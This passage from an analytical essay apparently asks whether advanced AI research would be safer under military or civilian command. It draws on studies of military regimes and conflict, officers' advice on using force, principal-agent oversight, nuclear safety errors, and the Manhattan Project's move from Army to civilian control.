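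Lai and Slater think that military governments fight because they are weak at home. A ruling party can use its organisation to reward supporters and keep the elite united. A junta can suppress protests but has fewer ways to win support, so it has more to gain from a foreign quarrel that rallies the public. This explanation does not depend on the general's own opinions, and Lai and Slater find that civilian governments controlled by military elites are as prone to conflict as generals who rule directly. Weeks replies that serious trouble at home is too rare to explain why military governments are more aggressive in general. The evidence on timing also counts slightly against Lai and Slater. New rulers have some time to build institutions, so they should have less need of a distraction in their first months, yet military rulers start conflicts soon after taking power.

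Debs and Goemans emphasize what happens to leaders after they lose power. Military dictators are more likely than civilian ones to be imprisoned or killed. Suppose that giving up a piece of disputed land would raise a ruler's chance of losing office by five percentage points. A ruler who expects to retire comfortably might accept that risk, but one who expects his successors to shoot him probably would not. The second ruler will reject some peaceful bargains that the first would accept, so war becomes more likely even if he doesn't want it.

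Weeks also argues that leaders are more careful about war when colleagues can remove them after a defeat. Here the fear of losing office encourages peace, whereas for Debs and Goemans it encourages war. The two arguments can both be right, because a leader who would lose office for making a concession has a reason to fight, while one who would lose office after a defeat has a reason to avoid wars he might lose.

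### Rule by one man and rule by officers

Weeks uses Lai and Slater's four types of dictatorship to separate the effect of a military background from the effect of unchecked power. The types differ in whether the rulers are soldiers and whether other members of the ruling group can restrain the leader.

| | Colleagues can restrain the leader | The leader rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Junta, such as Brazil from 1964 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin in Uganda |
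| Civilian | Machine, meaning a ruling party, such as communist Hungary | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq |

Weeks expected strongmen to be the most aggressive, followed closely by bosses, then juntas, with party machines far behind. She thought a military background would make little difference among leaders who rule alone, because the struggle for absolute power already favours violent and ambitious men. Comparing juntas with party machines is therefore the clearest test of whether soldiers are more aggressive, because the leader in both has colleagues who can stop him, but in a junta those colleagues are officers.

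This classification separates the danger of rule by soldiers from the danger of rule by one person, which the term "military dictatorship" combines. A committee of generals and a general who rules alone are both military governments. If the general who rules alone starts more conflicts, the reason may be that he answers to no one.

### Do threats produce both military rule and conflict?

Kim argues that the association between military rule and conflict is a selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises because the cases compared already differed. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose every government, military or civilian, has a 10 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a year when a neighbour threatens its territory, and a 2 per cent chance in a safe year. Suppose also that military governments are under threat in 75 per cent of years and civilian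 governments in 25 per cent.

| Invented numbers, per 100 years | Threatened years | Disputes started in them | Safe years | Disputes started in them | All disputes started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military governments | 75 | 7.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Civilian governments | 25 | 2.5 | 75 | 1.5 | 4 |

The military governments start disputes in 8 per cent of years and the civilian ones in 4 per cent. Both behave identically under the same conditions, so replacing the generals with civilians in any particular year would make no difference. The gap comes from the countries' neighbours, and a researcher who compared only the totals would wrongly attribute it to military rule.

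Kim plausibly explains why armies would govern in threatened countries. A state with a contested border needs a large army, and its rulers must give the officers money and autonomy so that the army can fight well. An army that can defend the state can also overthrow the government. The rulers could protect themselves by promoting officers for loyalty or dividing the army into competing units, but this would weaken the country's defences. Safer countries can keep their officers weak with less risk.

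His data support this account. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival, depending on how he defined rivalry. Rivalries over other matters had no clear effect, and territorial rivalries did not make other kinds of dictatorship more common.

Kim then studied which countries started disputes between 1946 and 2000. Each of his almost 850,000 observations records how one country behaved towards another in one year. He adjusted for military strength, shared borders, alliances, trade and the time since the last dispute. The table gives each type's odds of starting a dispute as a multiple of a democracy's, calculated from his published coefficients. The last column also adjusts for lasting differences between pairs of countries, since some pairs have frequent disputes whoever governs them.

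| Type of government | No adjustment for rivalries | Adjusted for territorial rivalries | Adjusted for all rivalries | Adjusted for territorial rivalries and lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Party machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Any two countries rarely have a dispute in a particular year, so these multiples are also close to ratios of yearly probabilities. If a democracy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a dispute with a certain country in a year (again an invented figure), a junta's chance would be about 1.8 in 1,000 before adjusting for rivalries. After adjusting for all rivalries, it would be about 1.3 in 1,000, slightly below a party machine's.

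Before Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, a junta's odds of starting an international conflict were almost one and a half times those of a party machine, a statistically significant difference. Kim writes that the association disappears with this control, which is a little too strong. The junta's odds were still about 26 per cent higher, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. The gap closed completely only when he also included rivalries over other matters.

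Kim also tried counting the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator, instead of the one that made the first military move. This matters because a government that expects an attack may strike first. When Kim used this measure and allowed for lasting differences between pairs of states, party machines started significantly more disputes than juntas, the opposite of what Weeks, and Lai and Slater, would predict.

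In another test, Kim separated territorial disputes from all others. Without adjusting for rivalries, juntas started more territorial disputes than party machines did, but not more disputes of other kinds. He reasons that officers who were generally fond of force would start more of both. The test is useful but inconclusive, because defending territory is an army's main task and officers might be especially aggressive about it.

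When Kim counted the disputes that each country started in a year, without pairing countries, juntas were no more aggressive than party machines even before he adjusted for rivalries, so there was no association for threats to explain. Lai and Slater had counted in much the same way and found an association, but they used a different list of military governments. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about which governments count as military.

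The most serious problem with Kim's argument is that military governments might create the threats he adjusts for. One of his two measures counts two states as rivals if they have had at least three militarised disputes over the same issues. A junta that repeatedly provokes its neighbour helps create such a rivalry, and the adjustment then attributes some of the junta's aggression to the rivalry. The other measure depends on whether leaders see another state as a threatening competitor, and officers may be quicker than civilians to do so.

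Suppose, in the invented example, that the military governments were under threat only 25 per cent of the time when they took power, and that their own behaviour raised the figure to 75 per cent. Military rule would then have doubled the number of disputes, although every number in the table would be the same. Kim concedes that military rulers may start rivalries to strengthen their position at home, but leaves the question to later research.

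Kim's argument does not depend entirely on these measures of rivalry. Juntas are still no more aggressive than party machines when he ignores rivalries and allows only for lasting differences between pairs of countries. He also compared the same pairs over time and found similar results. If military rule itself made states aggressive, a country such as Argentina should have started more disputes when officers took over from civilians, but Kim finds no such general pattern.

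Kim's most consistent finding is that bosses, the civilians who rule alone, were the most aggressive type of ruler. They ranked first in all twelve versions of his main test on pairs of countries, with a yearly probability of starting a dispute about three times that of democracies and six times that of monarchies. When he separated disputes by subject, however, bosses stood out only in those that were not about territory. Unchecked personal power is therefore a better-supported warning sign than military rule. The peaceful record of monarchies fits poorly with the theory of Debs and Goemans, which predicts that kings will be warlike because deposed kings also meet bad ends. But that theory is about involvement in wars, and most of Kim's disputes were much smaller.

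### Leaders who once served in the armed forces

Studying the careers of leaders across all kinds of government is another way to test Weeks's ideas about training. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2014) collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarised disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

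Their explanation combines the views of Weeks and Huntington. Military service makes people familiar and comfortable with using force, while those who fight in combat also learn the harm it does. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and President George W. Bush had served without fighting. Former rebels are different because they chose to challenge a state by force, which usually fails and often ends badly for the rebels. People willing to take that risk may remain willing to take risks in office.

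*How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012), an earlier draft, reports that combat veterans were no more likely than other leaders to start conflicts, except in extremely autocratic states and states with weak civilian control of the armed forces. Horowitz and Stam think that such states promote veterans who are unusually willing to use violence, and that military life there shapes veterans' attitudes differently. This fits Sechser's view that officers' caution depends on the institutions around them.

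The pattern could also reflect selection, since a country with dangerous neighbours may prefer a leader who has been a soldier. Horowitz and Stam adjusted for this throughout and separately examined leaders who reached office almost by chance, and the results held. This makes it more likely that military service itself affects leaders, though the effect may differ for people in lower positions. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), which Horowitz and Stam wrote with Cali Ellis, reports the same pattern for service without combat, but it comes from the same research and is not an independent confirmation.

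Military service is therefore too broad a category to predict how someone will use force. The officers best qualified to manage computer scientists may well have spent their careers in engineering, procurement or cyber operations and never have fought. Groves, for example, was an army engineer who had never fought. Nobody has tested whether the pattern among heads of state also holds for programme managers, but if it does, such officers would be a greater worry than former infantry commanders.

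### Officers in charge of research under an elected government

Most of the proposed reasons for military rulers' aggression would not apply to an American general in charge of an AI project. He would serve an elected government and would not need a foreign quarrel to stay in power. If the president dismissed him, he would probably retire on a pension. The president, the secretary of defense and Congress could all hold him responsible for failure. The remaining reason is his training, which might lead him to overestimate a rival or to favour research on attack over research on defence. Kim's results give some reason to doubt even this, because if military training alone made rulers aggressive, juntas should stand out in all of Kim's tests, and they do not.

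White's findings about officers in government may be more relevant, particularly if the head of the project attended meetings where the president discussed the use of force. But an officer in the cabinet takes part in many decisions that a laboratory director would never see.

The findings about unchecked leaders also apply to civilian projects. A classified AI project might answer directly to the president and be known to only a few members of Congress, so the people who could normally punish him for a reckless decision might not hear of it in time. This would be true whether a general or a civilian scientist directed the project. Kim's results give no reason to think that a president who controlled the project alone would be safer because he had never been a soldier. A military project with several well-informed overseers could be less dangerous than a civilian one with none.

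Selection would also complicate any future evidence about AI. A government is most likely to put AI research under military command when it already feels threatened, for example after discovering that a rival has stolen a model or is preparing an attack. If a conflict followed, the original threat might have caused both the military project and the conflict. But if the rival prepared to attack because a general had taken over, military command would have made the danger worse. Studies of military rule are little help in telling these cases apart, because they mainly record which government acted first, not how a rival interprets a change in who runs a laboratory.

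## Do officers who answer to civilians press for the use of force?

Since 1945, American officers have been about as willing as civilian officials to start a war, but they have usually wanted to use heavier force once one has begun. The main exception was in the early atomic age, when several senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. A general in charge of an AI project might likewise want to attack a rival that was catching up. The general's influence would depend on what he told his civilian superiors and how well they could check it.

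### Caution before a war and escalation during it

Huntington's *The Soldier and the State*, still the best-known account of the cautious officer, explains why officers who want more weapons are reluctant to fight. They expect the blame if they underestimate an enemy, so they assume the worst and warn politicians against promises the army cannot keep. War also endangers the forces they have spent their careers building. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, repeats two of Huntington's examples: a Russian officer who complained that war "spoils the armies", and American naval officers who thought the Civil War had ruined the navy.

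Huntington wanted politicians to leave military matters to officers, who in return would stay out of politics. He called this objective civilian control. It would be hard to apply to an AI laboratory, because a technical choice, such as whether to train a model to break into foreign networks, can also be a foreign policy choice.

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (Betts, 1991) compares military and civilian advice in 20 American decisions about intervening abroad and 10 about escalating, including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. On intervention, the military chiefs were generally no more aggressive than the civilians, and they often disagreed among themselves. On escalation, they usually wanted to use more force and to use it sooner. In 1964, for example, the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb 94 targets in North Vietnam quickly, while President Johnson and his defence secretary preferred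 to increase the pressure gradually. Betts also found that military advice influenced presidents most when officers opposed using force.

*Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver, 2002) supports the same conclusion with statistics from a much longer period. It compares American involvement in militarised disputes from 1816 to 1992 with the share of military veterans in the executive branch and Congress. When there were more veterans, the United States was less likely to start a dispute, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. Gelpi and Feaver chose veterans because their opinions on the use of force are closer to those of serving officers than to those of civilians who never served.

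Veterans are an imperfect substitute for officers. Many of the politicians in the study had served only a few years, in wartime, whereas the head of a military AI project would probably be a career officer. The share of veterans in politics also rises after major wars, when voters may be tired of fighting, and it is hard to separate the effect of having veterans in office from the effect of war-weariness. A further complication is that Horowitz and Stam found heads of state who had served without seeing combat especially likely to start conflicts.

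Officers' caution also depends on the purpose of the war. Feaver and Gelpi report in *Choosing Your Battles* that civilian leaders without military service were more likely than officers or veterans to favour using force. Much of this difference concerned human rights and other missions outside traditional defence. Recchia, for example, places civilian officials such as Samantha Power of the National Security Council staff at the interventionist end of the 2011 debate over Libya. A race with China over AI would be a traditional contest between great powers, so officers' reluctance to send troops on humanitarian missions is weak evidence that they would be cautious in such a race.

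The Pentagon also employs many civilians, who might adopt its outlook. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) compares their advice with that of State Department officials in 61 crises under presidents from Eisenhower to Carter. The Pentagon's civilians were more aggressive in 30 per cent of the crises and the diplomats in 25 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the rest, they took similar positions. This suggests that putting AI research under the Pentagon's civilian leaders would not by itself make their advice in a crisis more warlike. But Schub warns that departments may pursue their own interests more freely outside crises, when the president is paying less attention, and most AI research would happen at such times.

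The person chosen to lead an AI project may matter more than the department that runs it. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from their life histories, which is an indirect measure because two people with similar careers can hold different views. Presidents made more conflictual decisions when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for how hawkish the president was. This suggests that a hawkish civilian scientist could be a more dangerous choice to lead an AI project than a cautious admiral.

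### Why armed forces might prefer to attack

Other scholars think that armed forces make war more likely even when their officers do not want one. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), and Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), argue that military organisations tend to prefer offensive plans. An attacker chooses the time and place and can follow a rehearsed plan, while a defender has to react to the enemy. Offensive plans also call for larger forces and therefore larger budgets. A government also has less reason to interfere in a short, decisive campaign than in a long defence of its own territory.

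Van Evera explains how this preference could lead to war. Officers want governments to buy military force but do not particularly want them to use it. To justify the purchase, they exaggerate how hostile other countries are, how easy conquest would be and how much a country gains by striking first. Politicians who believe these claims may decide to fight. Officers may also come to believe their own claims after repeating them for years, which Van Evera calls "blowback". Or they may persuade the government to adopt plans that work only if the army attacks early, so that in a crisis each side is afraid to wait.

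Much of his evidence is about money. A 1971 study found that in every year since the Second World War the American armed forces had asked for 25 to 35 per cent more than the president and Congress considered adequate. In 1934 a Japanese admiral, Suetsugu Nobumasa, said that even war with the United States was acceptable "if it will get us a budget". Officers also tend to support the strategy that favours their own service. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted a nuclear strategy that required a very large bomber and missile force, while the Army and Navy were content with a much smaller one. The military's view of AI could therefore depend on which service ran the project.

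The crisis of July 1914 is the standard example of offensive plans helping to cause a war. German planners expected to fight both France and Russia and intended to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilisation, which left almost no time for diplomacy.

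Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals told him that this would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany, and on 30 July he ordered a general mobilisation. While the German chancellor was asking Austria-Hungary for restraint, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, urged it to mobilise against Russia. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. That day the Kaiser briefly believed that France might stay neutral and told Moltke to send the whole army east, but Moltke answered that this was impossible. On 4 August, German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

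Offensive planning therefore made the crisis worse by giving Germany a reason to act as soon as Russia mobilised and by turning a quarrel in eastern Europe into an invasion of Belgium and France. The politicians depended on officers to tell them what was possible, and the officers had prepared no alternative.

But Germany's political leaders had taken a great risk before any timetable mattered. On 5 and 6 July 1914 they promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that this could mean war with Russia. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that governments also had political reasons for offensive plans. France, for instance, needed Russia to threaten Germany from the east, which a purely defensive Russian army could not have done. On this view, many of the plans would have been offensive even if civilians had written them.

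In *Imagining War* (1997), a study of the French and British armed forces between the world wars, Elizabeth Kier disputes the idea that armed forces generally prefer attack to defence. In 1928 French politicians cut compulsory military service to one year, partly because the left feared that a professional army could be used against it at home. French officers believed that soldiers with so little training could only defend, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Other armies thought that short-service conscripts could attack. Kier concludes that what officers want depends on their organisation's culture and the limits that politicians set, so their interest in budgets and autonomy is not enough to predict it.

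Van Evera finds no worldwide pattern of officers being more eager for war than civilians. Israeli officers pressed for war before the 1956 and 1967 wars, as did Egyptian and Jordanian officers in 1967. But German generals were more cautious than Hitler before the Second World War, Marshal Mannerheim tried to keep Finland out of war in 1939, and Soviet commanders opposed the invasion of Afghanistan. Van Evera calls his count "back-of-the-envelope". He leaves out the armies that pressed for war before 1914, and Japan's before 1941, because he thinks their own propaganda had misled their officers. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether soldiers are warlike by nature, but less so when deciding whether to give them an AI project, because officers misled in this way would be just as dangerous.

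He also considers severe militarism rare, finding only two full cases, Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan, and at most a mild one in the United States early in the Cold War. The risk is greater where officers live apart from society, have wide autonomy and face little informed criticism. A secret AI project at a remote site could recreate some of these conditions on a small scale, even in a democracy. Specialists told Harris and Harris that such a project must attack its rivals' work from the first day, which is already an argument for the offensive.

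### Delegation, monitoring and punishment

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains why officers sometimes follow civilian wishes closely and sometimes do not. He treats the relationship as a principal-agent problem, like that between an employer and a worker who knows more about the job. Civilians, the principals, delegate work to officers, decide how closely to watch them and can punish disobedience. Officers can "work", by doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk". An officer can shirk without being lazy or openly disobedient, for example by delaying, leaking a plan to the press or exaggerating the number of troops an operation needs so that the president decides against it.

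In a simplified version, an officer would gain *G* by doing things his own way. Civilians will discover this with probability *p* and, if they do, punish him with probability *q*. He loses *C* if punished. He will shirk if *G* is greater than the expected punishment, *p* × *q* × *C*. If *G* is 10, *C* is 50, and both probabilities are one half, the expected punishment is 12.5 and he obeys. If secrecy reduces the chance of discovery to one in five, the expected punishment falls to 5 and he shirks. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an officer who obeys in an open programme might shirk in a secret one.

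Feaver argues that American officers mostly obeyed during the Cold War, even when they disagreed, because civilians watched them closely and they expected to be punished if they disobeyed. In the 1990s they resisted more, partly because they doubted that President Clinton would punish them. American officers who stalled over a use of force were typically trying to avoid it, as with Laos in 1961 and Haiti in 1994. This makes it less likely that an officer would start a conflict against the president's wishes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the officer would be open about a failed safety test.

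Feaver's account also supports Sechser's explanation of why American officers are careful. If they are cautious because they fear being punished for failure, then giving them a project that few outsiders understand would make them less cautious.

*Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show how fear of punishment can distort an officer's judgement, so harsher punishment is not always better. In the model, a general receives private information about whether it is a good time to attack. A competent general always reads the situation correctly, while an incompetent one is right half the time. If there is a 60 per cent chance that he is competent, his information is right 80 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the ruler would like him to act on it. After any battle, the ruler decides whether to keep or replace him.

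If dismissal means a quiet retirement, a general uses his information about whether the moment is good for battle, but he may ignore it if dismissal means prison or death. In the second case, he avoids battle even at a good moment if the ruler already thinks highly of him, because a defeat could ruin his reputation. If the ruler thinks he is worse than the available replacements, he attacks even at a bad moment, because only a victory can save him. Kedziora and Stone illustrate the difference between mild and harsh dismissal by contrasting Churchill's generals with Hitler's.

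The model is about battles, but the head of an AI project could face a similar choice. A director with a good reputation might put off a test that could embarrass him, and one whose project was behind schedule might release a system too early. Civilian directors would feel the same pressure. Close monitoring, with moderate penalties for honest failure and severe ones for concealment, would work better than a general threat to punish bad results.

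### American officers and preventive war, 1945–1954

The best historical evidence that officers might favour attacking a rival's research comes from the years when the United States was losing its nuclear monopoly. In *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994), Sagan argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to support preventive war. Their work leads them to see war with a rival as likely sooner or later, so they would rather fight while their side is still ahead. They also prefer to take the initiative, and think more about defeating the enemy than about governing the defeated country or keeping the support of allies.

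General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, was an early example of an officer who pressed for force. In January 1946 he wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country outside a firm alliance with it make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. He had no authority to order an attack, and the government did not follow his advice. But he had drawn a conclusion about foreign policy from more than three years of directing research, and the head of an AI project could do the same.

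In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if he received the order. The Air Force suspended him. President Truman told the public on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

Some officers raised the idea again after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. As in Betts's cases, officers disagreed. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected to the suggestion as contrary to American principles.

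Civilians also considered preventive war. In an August 1950 speech, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, proposed that Americans become "aggressors for peace", but the administration disowned the speech. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the government on nuclear weapons, favoured an early attack. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, shows that worry about the shrinking American lead was widespread among officials as well as officers. Eisenhower, a retired general, wondered in a private 1953 note whether the cost of an endless arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment. In late 1954 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

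Eisenhower's military experience seems to have made him more willing to overrule other officers. The Nation's *Why Armed Conflicts Almost Never Achieve Their Stated Goals* reports that he dismissed General Mark Clark's plan for an all-out assault in Korea as "madness". A president with no military background might find it harder to reject such advice, and even harder if the advice concerned an AI system that only the project's staff understood.

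These cases give Sagan's argument moderate support. Several officers in important posts recommended preventive attack, and some kept doing so after Truman had rejected it. But nobody has counted how many officers and civilians were for and against, so it is unclear how much more common the view was among officers. Civilian control over the final decision worked in this period, since both presidents refused and no officer tried to start a war without permission.

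### The Joint Chiefs in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs recommended a surprise air attack. When they met President Kennedy on 19 October, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told him that a blockade without an attack would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Several chiefs also wanted an invasion. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, supported bombing but was more hesitant about invading.

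Civilians also pressed for force during the Cuban missile crisis. On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers were leaning towards some kind of air strike. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and Paul Nitze, a civilian official at the Pentagon, continued to argue for one after others had changed their minds. On 22 October, hours before Kennedy announced the blockade, Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright urged him to invade. The blockade's main supporter in the early meetings was the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara.

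An officer also gave Kennedy one of the strongest reasons to hold back. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, told him that even a very successful attack was not certain to destroy every missile. Civilians need this kind of candid technical advice from the head of a dangerous programme, and Sweeney gave it even though it weakened the case for what most of his superiors wanted.

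The chiefs' advice changed less than the civilians'. On 27 October they recommended a large air strike within two days, followed by an invasion, unless there was clear proof that the Soviet Union was dismantling the missiles. When Nikita Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove them, most of the chiefs suspected a trick and still wanted to prepare an attack. This fits Betts's finding about escalation. Their advice was also more dangerous than they realised, because Soviet forces in Cuba numbered about 42,000, roughly four times the American estimate, and had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion.

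Kennedy could resist the chiefs because he had other sources of advice and several days to think. He learned of the missiles on 16 October and did not have to announce a decision until 22 October. If the staff of an AI project reported that a rival was days away from a decisive system, and only they could judge whether that was true, a president would have no other source of advice and would not have several days to think.

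### Running a dangerous technology

Huntington, Betts, and Gelpi and Feaver studied decisions about the use of force, but the manager of an AI project would mostly decide what to test, whom to tell about a failure and when to stop. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is closer to the manager's work because it examines how the American armed forces handled nuclear weapons from day to day.

Sagan found many dangerous errors that officers had not reported fully or had not learned from. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. The alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war. Pilots there began taxiing fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. The next day, the Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California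 as scheduled, although other missiles at the same base now carried nuclear warheads and Soviet observers might have mistaken the test for an attack.

Safety measures could themselves be dangerous. The Air Force kept a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, commanders in the United States might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

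Sagan gives several organisational reasons for such mistakes. Commanders had to keep weapons both safe and ready for immediate use, and extra precautions could cost money or slow a response. Secrecy prevented outsiders from noticing problems. Officers had reason to protect their unit's reputation, and investigators tended to blame the person who made the last error and leave the system unchanged. All this could happen in a military AI project racing a rival. It could also happen in a company, which has secrets, deadlines and a reputation to protect, although outside researchers and journalists can usually learn more about a company than about a classified programme.

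None of these errors, however, caused a nuclear explosion. Other researchers have studied American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, crowded deck with very few serious accidents. They attribute this safety to constant training, overlapping checks and a rule that even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. A military organisation can therefore be very safe when its members practise the same operation thousands of times and can see at once when something goes wrong. AI research offers much less repetition and immediate feedback, because each new model is different and a dangerous flaw may stay hidden.

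Officers can also be slow to accept new technology, which might make a military project less reckless but also less competent. Van Evera reports that in May 1940 the British Air Staff tried to stop production of the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters that won the Battle of Britain a few months later. He argues that innovation threatens the careers of officers who have no other possible employer. Officers who had built their careers on an AI project might be equally reluctant to close it if they found it was unsafe.

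Political leaders would also depend on the project for their information. Schub found that Pentagon officials and the Joint Chiefs spoke to presidents mostly about an enemy's forces, while diplomats spoke more about the enemy's politics and expressed more uncertainty. During the 1965 crisis in the Dominican Republic, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, while diplomats were unsure whom the local troops supported. Schub thinks officers are often right to be confident, because satellites and spy planes let them count tanks and missiles. But satellite images don't show how capable a rival's AI model is. Officers who were as confident about AI as they usually are about enemy forces could wrongly persuade a president that the United States was about to lose a race.

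Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear propulsion programme shows that officers can run dangerous research safely. Rickover directed the development of reactors for American submarines from the late 1940s, and the US Navy states that it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several, including one in July 1961, when the cooling system failed on the submarine K-19 and the sailors who improvised a repair died of radiation poisoning. Both programmes were secret military efforts in the same arms race, but Rickover also held a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, which gave him authority over reactor safety that ordinary naval commanders could not override.

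## What happened when civilians took over atomic research from the US Army?

The American atomic programme, which passed from the Army to a civilian commission on 1 January 1947, is the closest precedent for moving a decisive technology between military and civilian command. The commission withheld complete atomic bombs from the military for just over four years, and President Truman used that time to reserve for himself the decision to use them. Civilian command did not stop the arms race. The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the commission's scientists.

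### How the Army ran the Manhattan Project

General Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Groves answered to Henry Stimson, the civilian secretary of war, and to a small committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush, but he made most decisions himself.

Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become Army officers. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher feared that military rank would hinder free scientific argument. The laboratory stayed civilian, while the Army controlled the site, the money and contact with the outside world. An army that took over an AI laboratory might have to make the same concession, because the researchers could easily find other jobs.

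Groves's main security measure was compartmentalisation: each person learned only what the job required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima. Germany and Japan apparently never discovered the scale of the project. But the secrecy created dangers. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to press the Army for permission to tell them.

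Compartmentalisation did not stop Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same design. Two other spies, David Greenglass and George Koval, were American soldiers. Fuchs and Hall could learn so much partly because Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss one another's work, which sped up the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

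While running the project, Groves also directed intelligence on foreign atomic research and helped to tell his superiors how far rivals had got. In 1945 he suggested that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had expected three or four years, which was nearly right. Groves's error shows the risk of relying on one official for such estimates, since he may understate a threat even when one might expect him to exaggerate it.

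The Common Dreams opinion article *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats the Manhattan Project as a warning about arms races. Germany had given up serious work on a bomb before the American effort sped up, yet the Americans carried on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds. Criticizing them for carrying on is partly unfair, because the Allies lacked good evidence about Germany until late 1944. But by then the project had enough momentum to continue without its original reason.

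The military also directed the use of the bomb. Groves wrote the order of 25 July 1945 for the atomic attacks on Japan, and Stimson approved it. Truman agreed informally but signed nothing. Groves later said the president had decided not to interfere, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history on The President and the Bomb, a research website about nuclear command. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

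### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

In October 1945 Congress began to consider the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to write. The bill would have allowed, but not required, military control of atomic energy. It proposed a part-time board to govern the field. Serving officers could have sat on the board and filled the two most senior full-time posts, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

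*The Manhattan Project*, an online history, recounts that Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favour of the bill and that Oppenheimer accepted it with some misgivings. Many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it and began a publicity and lobbying campaign. The American Physical Society summarises their three main arguments: civilians should control atomic energy, secrecy would damage science, and the world needed international control of atomic weapons. The idea of international control led to the Baruch Plan, which failed at the United Nations.

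Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative with a full-time civilian commission. Groves objected that it had weak security rules, gave officers too small a role and left the bombs in civilian custody. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which strengthened the case for secrecy. Senator Arthur Vandenberg then secured an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee, which let officers follow the commission's work and give their views. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

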